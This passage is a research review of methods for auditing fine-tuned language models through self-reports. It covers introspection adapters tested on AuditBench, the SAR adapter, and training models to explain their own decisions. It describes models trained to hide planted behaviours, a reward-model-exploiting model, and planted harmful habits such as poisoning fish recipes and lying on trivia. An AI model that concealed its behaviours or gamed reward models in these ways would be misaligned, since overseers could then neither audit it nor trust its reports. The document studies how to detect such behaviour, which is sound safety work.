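The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained not to confess their planted behaviours. A language model acts as the investigator. It questions the target model, may use an auditing tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. With an introspection adapter as its tool, the investigator succeeded in 59 per cent of audits, averaged over 16 runs per model. The next-best tool reached 53 per cent, and the best tool based on the model's internals, a trained activation reader, reached 44 per cent.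 Sheshadri and colleagues had found that the strongest earlier tools used other models to generate varied prompts for the target, and the adapter's lead over such skilful questioning is modest.

When the researchers questioned the models with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 gave at least one correct description. This is a much easier standard than the one behind the 59 per cent result, because a single correct answer counts even among many wrong ones, and an auditor would not know which to believe.

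In the Qwen3 family, the share of answers that correctly described a new behaviour from a familiar category rose from 37.7 per cent at 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 per cent at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed low at every size, so size alone did not explain the improvement. Training on more categories of behaviour also helped. With Qwen3-14B, going from one category to seven raised the rate on familiar categories from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent. On AuditBench behaviours, which resemble none of the categories, the rate rose from 1.9 to 10.0 per cent with five categories and then stopped rising. At that model size, most of what the adapter learned still applied only to the kinds of behaviour it was trained on.

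The adapter can also describe habits that the original model already had. The researchers trained new introspection adapters on top of two AuditBench models, one of which praised the work of Anthropic researchers whatever its quality. The training never asked the models to describe their AuditBench behaviours. Even so, 8 to 10 per cent of answers described them afterwards, compared with none before. When such behaviours were instead added after adapter training, 22 to 26 per cent of answers described them. The lower figures are more relevant to auditing a commercial model, because nearly everything such a model knows was there before any adapter was trained.

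A harder case was a copy of a model from an earlier auditing exercise, which had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the models that score another model's replies during training. It had 52 habits that served the aim of scoring well. Over 100 questions, the model described 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 had arisen through generalization rather than direct training. But the model never stated its central aim, and Shenoy and colleagues describe the 16 habits as symptoms. A reader who knew the aim could anticipate habits missing from the list, which matters if a self-report is meant to help someone predict the model. The failure is not surprising, since every description in the adapter's training covered a single behaviour. The adapter partly succeeded in tests on models whose fine-tuning had been deliberately concealed.

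The adapter's worst fault is that it reports behaviours that are not there. It tends to attribute a behaviour from its training set to a model that has none of them, especially the original model. The training set probably encourages this, because none of its 682 models came with a description such as "I have no unusual habits". Some of the models with rare behaviours also never showed them in testing, but the adapter still learned to report them. Leaving these models out made no clear difference in a smaller trial. The mix of behaviours in the training set also affects what the adapter reports. Adding a category of harmless expert characters cut its average rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples taught it not to predict harmful behaviour.

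The researchers also trained an adapter on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model has a particular behaviour, and it judged more than 90 per cent of the proposed behaviours correctly. Asking again about each reported behaviour in this form may help auditors filter out false reports.

*Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, an outside re-test presented as a poster at an August 2026 workshop, raises a different doubt. It used the released Llama adapter and a set of steering vectors that make a model play various characters. In a small experiment, the "spy" vector detected planted habits about as often as the adapter did, though apparently with less precision. That vector came from prompts about playing characters, not about describing oneself. This result supports Shenoy and colleagues' view that their adapter mostly brings out an ability the model already has,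 but it also suggests that part of the adapter's effect could be a shift towards a character that likes to reveal secrets. The poster reports too that nearly all of the adapter's confessions were wrong when a misleading opening was written for the model's reply. The original model was just as easy to mislead without the adapter.

Shenoy and colleagues describe their result somewhat inconsistently. They call it "faithful introspection" in their ICML 2026 abstract, but write in the full paper that introspection in the strict sense, with privileged access, still needs testing.

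### An adapter made for one model

Kutsyk and Zieliński published a different approach, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), in July 2026. SAR learns from the model under audit and the data used to fine-tune it. It doesn't need a collection of other models, or a correct description of what the model learned, which nobody would know in a real audit.

Take the model that switches to French. Its training data had 500 prompts in English. A rare marker preceded 150 of them, and the replies to those were in French. The other 350 had ordinary English replies. SAR first measures what this training did to the model. It runs the model on its training prompts and on an equal number of unrelated prompts, and records the activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the reply would begin. At each of eight layers ℓ, the behaviour direction is the difference between the averages:

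v_ℓ = mean of h_ℓ over training prompts − mean of h_ℓ over unrelated prompts,

where h_ℓ stands for the activations at layer ℓ. The prompts contain no French. If the direction has anything to do with French, that part comes from the model's preparation to answer in French, which it learned in fine-tuning.

SAR then trains a reporting adapter, with the weights of the fine-tuned model fixed, to reduce

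L = L_CE + λ_A L_A + λ_S L_S.

The **cross-entropy loss, L_CE**, is the ordinary loss for predicting text, applied to 37 general questions about the model's behaviour. Each comes with an unfinished reply, such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I". None of them mentions French, triggers or any other specific behaviour. They make the model more likely to say in English that it does something unusual, instead of saying, as it usually does, that it is a helpful assistant.

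**Alignment, L_A.** While the model answers, this term pulls its activations towards the behaviour direction:

L_A = average over layers of max(0, η − cos(h_ℓ, v_ℓ)).

The target cosine similarity η is only 0.2, and the penalty disappears once the activations reach it. The penalty is designed to keep the learned concept active when someone asks about the model, which fine-tuning often does by accident, according to the constant-vector account.

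**The stabilizing cap, L_S.** Thinking of French, so to speak, is likely to make a model speak French. The cap is supposed to make it talk about French instead. To find the difference, Kutsyk and Zieliński wrote pairs of replies with the same content. One pair explains why the Moon looks bright. The first reply begins "In Spanish culture, the Moon looks bright because", in English, and the other makes the same statement in Spanish. Both involve the idea of Spanish, so subtracting their activations should cancel that idea and leave a direction s_ℓ that runs from performing a behaviour to describing it. They averaged over 168 pairs, covering five languages, six formats and three characters, and left French out. The penalty is

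L_S = average over layers of max(0, τ_ℓ − cos(h_ℓ, s_ℓ)),

so it applies only when the activations fall below a threshold τ_ℓ and the model is drifting into performance.

To see whether every part is necessary, the researchers removed them one at a time and asked the French-switching model 100 questions about itself, five times each:

| Version of SAR | Answers that describe the habit in English | Answers in French, out of 500 |
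|---|---|---|
| Complete | 16.6% | 7 |
| Without alignment | 4.8% | 1 |
| Without cross-entropy | 0% | 498 |
| Without the stabilizing cap | 5.2% | 0 |
| Random direction in place of the behaviour direction | 0% | 0 |

These figures come from a fixed point in training; at its best point, the main version of SAR described the habit in 57 per cent of answers. The zero for the random direction is the most informative result, because it shows that the reports depend on what the direction represents, not just on the activations being changed.

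Removing the cap reduced correct descriptions by two thirds, even though the model gave no answers in French without it. With a stronger pull towards the behaviour direction (η = 0.5), removing the cap raised the number of French answers from 1 to 12, so it had been preventing some, as intended. But correct descriptions also fell from 30.6 to 1.4 per cent. That is nearly 150 fewer correct descriptions, which 11 extra French answers cannot explain. The cap evidently improves reports in some way beyond stopping the model from performing the behaviour.

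Small changes in the settings also had large effects. The share of correct descriptions was 12.0 per cent at η = 0.10, 1.8 per cent at 0.15, 16.6 per cent at 0.20 and 35.2 per cent at 0.30. Kutsyk and Zieliński describe this as a broad range of usable values, but the variation looks at least as much like noise from single training runs. If it is noise, the difference between 16.6 and 5 per cent is less reliable than the results of 0 per cent.

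### SAR against introspection adapters

The comparison of the two methods used seven fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B with planted behaviours, and a control. A question counted as a success if at least one of five answers described the behaviour. SAR succeeded on 66 per cent of questions on average, and the introspection adapter on 39 per cent.

An LLM judged whether each answer described what the model had learned. It was somewhat lenient, so four people and two AI models re-rated a sample. The table gives the share of individual answers that were correct, adjusted for these new ratings. These shares are usually lower than the success rates per question, which allow five attempts.

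| Planted behaviour | SAR | Introspection adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to French after a marker | 57% | 4% |
| Adds French phrases if the prompt contains French | 30% | 100% |
| Replies in the format of a computer terminal after a personal aside | 17% | 75% |
| Rephrases word-counting tasks as requests for cooperation | 9% | 0% |
| Gives false answers to trivia questions | 73% | 16% |
| Adds poison to fish recipes | 77% | 10% |
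| Names formerly German cities | 40% | 15% |

Each adjustment is based on about 14 answers, so the individual figures are rough. For the German cities, the judge had scored SAR at only 3 per cent.

The introspection adapter either works very well or hardly at all. It always recognized the model that adds French phrases but almost never the one that switches to French, though the two habits are nearly the same. Its two high scores may not reflect a general skill. Both high-scoring models come from Shenoy and colleagues' collection, and when Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed how that collection was probably divided, both datasets fell in the portion used for training. They could not confirm that the released adapter used this division. The adapter failed on the model that rephrases tasks, which comes from the same collection.

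Its success also depended on how the audited model had been fine-tuned. When the researchers trained the model to add French phrases using a larger and stronger adapter than Shenoy and colleagues had used, the introspection adapter's success rate per question fell from 100 to 10 per cent, while SAR stayed between 61 and 81 per cent. An auditor cannot choose how other people train their models, so this is a serious weakness.

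This comparison may disadvantage introspection adapters, which do better on larger models, because it used a model with 14 billion weights while the AuditBench result used one with 70 billion. Kutsyk and Zieliński did not run SAR on AuditBench because they lacked the resources for 56 separate rounds of training. SAR also worked on one other model, Gemma 4 12B. It succeeded on an average of 62 per cent of questions across four behaviours, and on each behaviour it did better than the model without SAR.

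The introspection adapter and SAR differ more in the kind of false reports they give than in the number. By the judge's count, 59 per cent of all the introspection adapter's answers named a specific behaviour that the model did not have, compared with 29 per cent of SAR's. Kutsyk and Zieliński say that SAR "roughly halves" the rate, but their raters found a smaller advantage, with the introspection adapter's rate between 1.3 and 1.7 times SAR's. The introspection adapter's errors were concentrated in the models whose behaviour it could not identify. For the model that switches to French and the one that rephrases tasks, at least 99 per cent of its answers confidently described behaviours the model did not have. An auditor would see equally confident statements whether the adapter had completely succeeded or completely failed. When SAR was wrong, it more often gave a partial description or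 said something true of any chatbot.

The control was a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions with replies written by people. This training had taught it at most to be more thorough. Without a reporting adapter, the model reported this trait for 55 per cent of the questions. SAR raised this to 72 per cent, and the introspection adapter lowered it to 36 per cent, mostly by replacing a dull but correct answer with an invented quirk. Because the control did have a trait to report, this result is little evidence of what SAR would do with a model that had none. All 37 of SAR's training replies were written as if there were something to admit, so SAR would probably invent traits for such a model in some cases.

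### Do the reports go beyond the data?

SAR requires the fine-tuning data, and an auditor who has the data could read it instead. So a report is useful only if it reveals something that is not obvious from the examples.

Kutsyk and Zieliński looked for this in the three models whose behaviour had generalised beyond their training. They classed a correct report as narrow if it repeated the examples (for instance, that the model can say the moon is made of cheese) and as broad if it described the general habit. For the model trained on false trivia, the judge counted 420 broad reports in SAR's 500 answers and none in the introspection adapter's. One of SAR's broad reports was "On some questions, I tend to say things that are not true."

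The raters accepted only about three in ten of the reports that the judge had called broad, which would leave between 110 and 150 of the 420. For the German cities, the judge counted 37 broad reports for the introspection adapter against 13, but the raters' verdicts would change this to about 4 against 11. SAR still leads on all three models, but with far fewer broad reports than originally counted.

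An auditor may not learn much from even a broad report, because anyone who reads a few thousand false trivia answers will suspect that a model trained on them now says false things. A fairer comparison for the introspection adapter would be a language model that reads the dataset and predicts how the fine-tuned model will behave. The German cities dataset would make the best test, because someone reading it might not predict that the model would bring up the Third Reich.

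That model was also SAR's hardest case because the concept of Germany was active even on unrelated prompts. Subtracting the average over those prompts, as SAR's standard procedure does, therefore removed part of the behaviour too. Kutsyk and Zieliński avoided this by taking the average from the model before fine-tuning, but the judge still rated SAR successful on only 13 per cent of questions. The standard procedure is less able to isolate a behaviour the more widely it has spread, although widespread behaviours are the ones an auditor most needs to know about.

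The researchers also tested whether the reports reflect what the model has learned or only what is in its training data. They saved the French-switching model at five points during fine-tuning and trained a new SAR adapter for each. They measured how far the model had acquired the behaviour by scoring its replies from 0 to 1 for how French they were, then subtracting the average score without the marker from the average with it. At the two earliest points, this measure was 0.00 and 0.26, and SAR succeeded on at most 8 per cent of questions. At the three later points, the measure was at least 0.70 and SAR succeeded on more than half.

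The dataset was the same throughout, so an adapter that only repeated the data should have done equally well at every point. This is good evidence that SAR's reports depend on the model, at least for this behaviour. The researchers did not repeat the test on the false trivia or the fish recipes, whose training prompts reveal more about the subject.

### Cost and access

All these methods require access to the audited model's weights, or at least permission to add an adapter to it, but they suit different people.

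| | Diff interpretation tuning | Introspection adapters | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data of the audited model | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, or similar data |
| Preparation | Thousands of models with known changes | Hundreds of models with known behaviours | One set of paired replies for each original model |
| Work for each new audit | Attach the adapter and ask | Attach the adapter and ask | Train a new adapter |
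| Behaviours covered | Only the kind it was trained on | Many, but unpredictably | All seven tested, some of them weakly |

The preparation for diff interpretation tuning is cheap on a small model. Goel and colleagues trained each topic model on Qwen3-4B in about 29 seconds of computing time for less than two cents, so 4,660 of them cost about 75 dollars. Shenoy and colleagues used a model more than 17 times that size and longer datasets, and they list the expense among their method's main limitations. They could probably have done less training, since using 40 per cent of the behaviours preserved all of the performance on AuditBench.

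A company that lets thousands of customers fine-tune the same model could spread that expense over all of them and check a customer's model without seeing the customer's data. A hospital that has fine-tuned a single model on its own records would do better with SAR, because training the adapter takes at most 200 steps on one graphics processor and the hospital already has the data. The procedure has so far worked only on models fine-tuned to imitate examples. Kutsyk and Zieliński have not yet tried it on behaviours learned through reinforcement learning, where there may be no set of example replies and where some of the most worrying habits arise.

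A report from any adapter can serve as a hypothesis. "I switch to French" is easy to test once somebody has thought of it, and such a test would expose many false reports. It would also miss some true ones, because the reports seldom identify the trigger correctly. An auditor who tries a hundred ordinary prompts and sees only English cannot tell whether the habit is invented or real but appears only with the trigger.

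## Training models to explain their own decisions

Introspection adapters learn from hundreds of planted behaviours. Individual decisions are easier to work with because researchers don't need to plant anything. A researcher can delete a sentence from a prompt, see whether the model's answer changes, and use the result as a correct explanation to train on.

### The weights behind a choice

One 2025 experiment still used planted knowledge, but the knowledge was unusually precise. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, using random weights for five attributes. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Jason Bourne chose between central vacuum systems. In a new conversation, the researchers asked how heavily the model had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. Atkinson and colleagues later used the same random-weight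 design for Gregor Samsa's choice between washing machines.

To score the answers, they estimated the weights that the model actually used from its choices. Their method was logistic regression, which assumes that

P(chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + … + w₅d₅))),

where dᵢ is the difference between options A and B on attribute i, divided by that attribute's range, and wᵢ is the weight. Suppose that in 100 pairs of condos, A is larger by half the range and otherwise identical, and the model chooses A 73 times. The log odds are ln(73/27), or about 1. Since d is 0.5, the weight for size is 2. If A is instead brighter by half the range and the model chooses it 62 times, the log odds are about 0.5 and the weight for natural light is 1. In the experiment all five attributes varied at once, and the regression found the weights that best fitted all the choices together.

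The final step is to correlate the estimated weights with the reported ones. The invented figures below show what two levels of correlation look like for one character:

| Attribute | Weight estimated from choices | Less accurate report (r = 0.49) | More accurate report (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 | 40 | 60 |
| Natural light | 1 | −20 | −10 |
| Ceiling height | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| Quiet surroundings | −1 | 10 | 0 |
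| Age of building | −2 | −30 | −40 |

Ceiling height had no effect on the choices, but the less accurate report ranks it as the most important attribute. The more accurate report ranks size first but still gives ceiling height far too much weight.

Before the models had any training in reporting, the correlation between the weights they reported and the weights they used was about 0.5 across all the characters. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75. The highest correlation observed for people describing their own choices is about 0.8. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from what people usually want in a condo.

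The researchers also tested 100 new characters whose choices were not in the training data, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. For these, the models relied on their existing assumptions about each character. Training on reports about the original characters raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This result matters more for the proposed test of interpretability because nobody had planted these preferences, but it is also harder to interpret. Common sense is a good guide to what a model will assume about cereals, which may account for much of the original 0.46. The training reports described random weights, so they cannot have improved the models' common sense, but they may have clarified the question. A model that prefers low prices might report 90, meaning "very important", when the regression gives price a negative weight.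 Learning to write −90 would raise the correlation without improving the model's self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the models' reports draw on the process behind their choices or on a separate description stored during fine-tuning.

### Labels from interpretability experiments

In the attribute experiment, the correct reports came from the model's behaviour alone. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* produced training labels for three types of question, using experiments on a model's internals as well as its behaviour.

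**What does a feature encode?** A feature is a direction in the activations that a separate tool has picked out, ideally one that stands for a single concept. The researchers inserted this direction into a prompt in place of a word and trained the model to produce the feature's label. The labels came from a public database, in which language models had described each feature from the texts that activated it most. For example, a feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might be labeled "city names".

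To test which activations cause an output, the researchers ran a model on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". They recorded whether the answer changed, and to what, as the label.

**Which input words mattered?** They added a hint such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, then removed it. The label again recorded whether the model's answer changed, and to what.

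The researchers compared a model trained to explain itself with a different model trained on the same labels. For questions about features, Llama 3.1 8B was the model explaining itself and Qwen3-8B was the other model. For the remaining questions, they swapped the two models.

| Question | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Explained by itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a feature (judge's score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
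| Effect of replacing activations (exactly right) | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint (exactly right) | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer on 929 of the 1,395 test questions, or 67 per cent, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time. It evidently did not detect, or did not report, how much hints influenced its answers.

Training a model to explain itself also took little data. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final score for describing features, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

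The advantage seems to depend more on the explaining model being similar to the model it describes than on the two being the same. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, described Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, scoring 77.0. Llama 3.1 70B, which is far larger but represents concepts differently, scored at most 74.1. The gap was wider when the models described complete activations, which none of them had trained on, instead of isolated features. These descriptions were scored on a different scale, which measures how well a description predicts where the activation occurs. Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.7, the 70B model at most 33.8 and Qwen 21.1.

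Poor labels make the scores less informative than they look. When a person examined 100 feature descriptions that the judge had given zero, only about 27 were plain errors by the model, and a larger number came from poor labels. In one case, the database listed a feature as concerning computational terms, while the model correctly wrote that it marked contrasts such as "rather than". A model trained on such labels partly learns the mistakes of the model that wrote them.

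Another concern is that Qwen could evidently work out most of the answers from the text. When the researchers left the activation out of the question, the accuracy of Qwen's self-explanations fell only from 64.0 to 59.9 per cent. Li warns about shortcuts of this kind. In "Paris is the capital of", "Paris" obviously matters more than "the", so a model can point to the right word without using any information about itself.

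### A moving target

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* left the model under study unchanged and trained a copy to explain it. A developer who wants the deployed model to explain itself has to train that model, which may change the behaviour that the training labels describe.

Suppose a model answers A when a hint says A, and B without the hint. The correct label is "my answer would change to B". If training on thousands of such labels makes the model less inclined to follow hints, it may start answering B in both cases. The label would then be false, and further training on it would reward the model for describing how it used to behave. Li considers this one of the main obstacles to training at scale. Developers can keep regenerating the labels, which is expensive, or keep the old ones and hope that the model's behaviour does not change too much.

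Researchers can also prevent the shift by keeping the language model frozen. In *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues do this and train only a tiny adapter that adjusts an activation before the model reads it. Their simplest adapter multiplies the activation by one number and adds a fixed vector, so it needs only 4,097 numbers for activations with 4,096 entries. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, another version of the work, notes that explanations without such an adapter "sometimes sound sensible yet are entirely made up". The method suits questions about a particular activation, but it does not make the model more likely to mention a hint in ordinary conversation.

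In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) keep measuring which words change a model's answers as they train it to explain them. In one example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and decides that he wanted to be helpful. If the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model may decide instead that he wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer has to mention the secrecy. At each training step, the current model answers with and without the inserted word. It receives a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions a word that changed the answer or omits one that did not, and no reward otherwise.

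Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between how much an inserted word influenced the model's decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that mentions every inserted word, or none, scores zero. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, training raised the correlation from nearly zero to as much as 0.664.

The researchers also tried ordinary supervised training, teaching the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became about as good at this, with correlations above 0.66. Yet when asked to explain a decision, they still tended to leave out the influential word, so a user who did not suspect the influence and ask about it directly would often not learn of it.

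### Explanations that follow the changed model

Keeping the old labels turns out to work better than one would expect. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B, separately, on three tasks:

- **Hints.** The model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint. Would its answer change without the hint?
- **Moral judgments.** The model judges people who describe their own conduct on the web forum Reddit and ask whether they were in the wrong. Would its verdict change without a system prompt that frames the story?
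- **Refusals.** The model receives a harmful or harmless request from a user with a stated role, such as a sex-education teacher. Would it switch between refusing and complying if nobody had stated the role?

These questions are difficult for a model of this size. With a few examples in the prompt but no training, it gave exactly the right explanation in only 14 to 18 per cent of cases.

Guo and colleagues measured the original model's behaviour once, wrote the correct explanations and never updated them. The training loss was

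L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))].

The first term trains the model to answer question q with explanation e. The second discourages changes in behaviour. It grows as the probabilities p that the model now assigns to its ordinary answers move away from the original model's probabilities p₀. The number λ sets the weight of the second term.

Behaviour shifted anyway, though less than it would have without the second term. The researchers could therefore compare the explanations with both the original behaviour, which the labels described, and the new behaviour, which no label described. On the hint task, 78.5 per cent of explanations matched the original behaviour and about 88 per cent matched the new one. Where the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the new one 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for moral judgments and 63 per cent for refusals.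 Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. They also found it on the hint task in four other models with 4 to 32 billion weights.

To check whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. This copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5 per cent of the time, so the changed model had a real advantage in explaining itself.

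One possible reason is that a model learns to explain an answer by reusing the computation that produces it, so the explanation changes when the answer does. Guo and colleagues tested this by replacing activations at many points in the network and measuring the effects on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the trained model, compared with 0.20 in the original model. This is good but incomplete evidence that the answer and the explanation share computation. The explanation also has to state the answer the model would give without the hint, and for that answer the effects were related only when activations were replaced in one direction.

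#### When the coupling fails

Without the second term in the loss, the result reversed, and explanations matched the model's original behaviour better than its new behaviour. The behaviour had also changed much more. During training, the model's answers with and without the hint both matched the original model's in about 54 per cent of cases, compared with 86 per cent when the term was included. Guo and colleagues suspect that explanations match the model's behaviour as it changes only if most of the labels remain accurate throughout training.

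They tested this by generating new labels at every step and deliberately making some of them wrong. The explanations matched the model's behaviour when at least 70 per cent of the labels were right, but accuracy fell sharply at 60 per cent or less. In another experiment, they replaced Qwen's labels with labels describing Llama 3.1 8B. The two sets agreed in only 53 per cent of cases, but the trained model's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than that of either original model, though accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent.

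A fixed threshold of 70 per cent can't explain both results. The threshold appeared when the researchers trained with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) five times higher than usual, which they chose because wrong labels did little damage at the usual rate. Raising the learning rate in the standard set-up produced more drift and a larger advantage for the new behaviour, the opposite of what they expected. They acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete. The coupling is well supported, but a developer could not yet predict when it will occur.

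This effect may also not occur with small adapters. Guo and colleagues changed all the model's weights in their main experiments. When they used LoRA adapters on the hint task, explanations did not favour the new behaviour at ranks up to 80, and began to do so only at rank 96. Much of the work on reporting planted behaviours uses far smaller adapters.

#### Behaviour learned alongside the explanations

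In the experiment most relevant to learned knowledge, the researchers trained Qwen on arbitrary answers to nonsense questions they had written, such as which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen". At the same time, they trained it to explain the effect of hints on ordinary questions, but never on nonsense ones. It then correctly explained the effect of hints on 90.5 per cent of the nonsense questions it had learned. A model given the same explanation training but not trained on the nonsense questions predicted this behaviour no better than chance.

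Accuracy on new nonsense questions was 79.8 per cent. The model had no answer to recall for these questions and followed the hint, so it only had to say which letter it would have picked without it. The original model could not do even this and tended to repeat the hint.

The models' explanations also tracked their behaviour after more realistic changes to training. In one case, Guo and colleagues added warm, empathetic conversations to the training data, which makes models more inclined to agree with users. The model's explanations of how it responded to hints changed along with its behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues had reported a simpler version of this effect, in which a model correctly predicted its own behaviour after they modified the model. If the effect holds in larger systems, developers could use self-reports to notice side effects of training without measuring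 a new set of labels each time.

The training changed most scores on general tests by only a few points, but one model trained to explain refusals, with ordinary web text mixed into the training data, lost nearly 7 points on a test of truthfulness and about 5 on school mathematics. The method requires behaviour that varies. Qwen so rarely switched from complying to refusing because of a user's role that the trained model never learned to report such a switch.

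### Transfer to other tasks

Each of Guo and colleagues' models explained one kind of influence, and the questions and answers followed a template. Users will ask about other things and phrase their questions differently, so it matters how far the skill transfers.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested this with one-word explanations. They erased each word of a text in turn and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell. They treated the word whose erasure caused the largest fall as the correct explanation. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". After training, they counted an explanation as faithful if erasing the word it named changed the model's answer.

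For a model with 13 billion weights that judged the sentiment of social media posts, the share of faithful explanations rose from 14.0 to 25.5 per cent. A perfect score was impossible because in many texts no single word determines the answer. Even the measured labels passed the test only 30.4 per cent of the time in a sample of the training texts.

The same training on sentiment raised faithfulness by 7.2 percentage points on judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 4.4 points on sorting news by topic. Training directly on those tasks raised it by 12.2 and 9.6 points, so roughly half of the benefit carried over. These gains came when the model had to name the important word. When it instead had to blank the word out or rewrite the sentence so that its answer would change, training on one task did little for the others. Within a task, a model that had learned to name the word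 also became better at rewriting the sentence, which suggests it had learned more than a format.

Cheah and colleagues found similarly mixed results. On two datasets held out of training, the correlation between influence and mention reached 0.691, as high as on the training datasets. But training on random inserted words did little to teach models to disclose the influence of a user's stated opinion. Llama showed some transfer from inserted words to user opinions but none in the other direction, and Qwen showed none in either.

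All of these models are small, and those that Doi and colleagues used date from 2023. Larger models may be better at explaining their decisions before any training. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer to it would change, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's size and how often it succeeded.

### From single decisions to general knowledge

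Of these results, the attribute weights come closest to a report of general knowledge, whereas an explanation that involves a hint covers only one question. Five numbers summarise every choice a character makes, so a person who knows them can predict choices that nobody has tried.

Explanations of many single decisions can together reveal a general pattern. If a model trained on the pneumonia records could report, for each asthmatic patient, that its estimate of the risk would be higher without the asthma, a doctor would soon see the pattern. But the doctor, not the model, would be generalizing, and would have to think of asthma first. In their questions, Guo and colleagues name the hint or role whose influence the model should assess, and the attribute questions list all five attributes. Doi and colleagues let the model pick the word, but only from the text it was given.

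A model may also explain single decisions well without being able to describe its behavior in general. It can say what it would answer without a hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question again. Agarwal's recipe models, for example, predicted their own recipes well but could hardly name the ingredients they had learned to avoid.

A researcher could test this directly by asking one of Guo and colleagues' models how often it follows hints in general and comparing its reply with the measured rate. Further training could then reduce that rate, say from 67 to 20 per cent, without any examples of the general question. If the model's estimate fell by a similar amount, the coupling between its self-reports and its behaviour would extend from single decisions to general habits. If its explanations of single answers changed but its estimate did not, it would have learned only to work out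 each case separately.

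## Scoring reports without relying on opinion

If a model's self-report is that it follows 20 per cent of hints, a researcher can score it by comparing that figure with the measured rate. Most self-reports are descriptions in words, which are harder to score. For example, one function in *Connecting the Dots* divides a whole number by 3 and rounds down. Suppose a model learns this function from inputs between −99 and 98 and describes it as "divide by 3 and drop the fraction". Most readers would accept that answer, but it is wrong for negative numbers that are not multiples of 3, which make up a third of the inputs.

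The error affects negative numbers. Dividing −10 by 3 gives about −3.33, which rounds down to −4, but dropping the fraction leaves −3. The description is right for the 99 inputs from 0 to 98 and for the 33 negative multiples of 3, which have no fraction to drop, for a total of 132 out of 198.

A scoring method should detect this error, and it should not give high scores to reports that are bad in other ways. A model could copy its data by listing all 198 inputs with their outputs. It could say vaguely that the function returns roughly a third of its input. Or it could say something true but useless, such as that the function always returns a whole number.

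### Matching a planted answer

Researchers who planted a behaviour in a model can compare the model's report with their own description of the behaviour. An LLM judge usually makes the comparison because there are thousands of reports. Kutsyk and Zieliński used GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. They gave it the correct description and the model's report, and asked whether both identified the same specific type of behaviour.

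Scoring still depends on opinion because the judge's instructions use examples to set how strict to be. In one example, the model gives very long responses when a short answer would do. The judge is told to accept "I have issues with response length" and to reject "I sometimes communicate poorly". The accepted report would fit equally well if the model's answers were far too short. A judge this lenient would presumably accept "drop the fraction", and perhaps "roughly a third" too. It should at least reject "returns a whole number", because that doesn't identify a particular function.

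The six raters who later checked the judge did not see its verdicts or know which method had produced each report. They were the first author, three volunteers and two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A standard measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is how often two raters agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. On a sample of 173 reports, the judge and the majority of raters had a kappa of 0.53. The human majority upheld 64 per cent of the reports that the judge accepted, and the judge accepted 80 per cent of those that the human majority accepted. It therefore accepted about 25 per cent too many (0.80/0.64 = 1.25).

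The first author and the two AI raters agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the judge, which suggests that the judge had a consistent bias. But the judge's agreement with the majority of the three volunteers was only 0.31, so it is unclear whose opinion should be the standard. On the finer question of whether a report was broad or narrow, the judge's agreement with the majority of all raters was 0.15, barely better than chance.

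The judge was also much more lenient about some behaviours than others. Raters upheld 25 of 28 votes on accepted reports of switching to French, but only 3 of 29 on accepted reports of rephrasing tasks as requests for cooperation. No single discount can fix that, so the researchers corrected each rate separately:

corrected rate = j q⁺ + (1 − j) q⁻.

Here j is the share of reports the judge accepted, q⁺ is the share of raters' votes in favour of those reports, and q⁻ is the same share for the reports it rejected. For SAR on the model that names formerly German cities, j was 0.03 and the corrected rate was 0.40. The accepted reports can contribute at most 0.03 to that rate. The formula is sound, but nearly all of this score comes from votes on rejected reports, and the raters saw only about seven of those.

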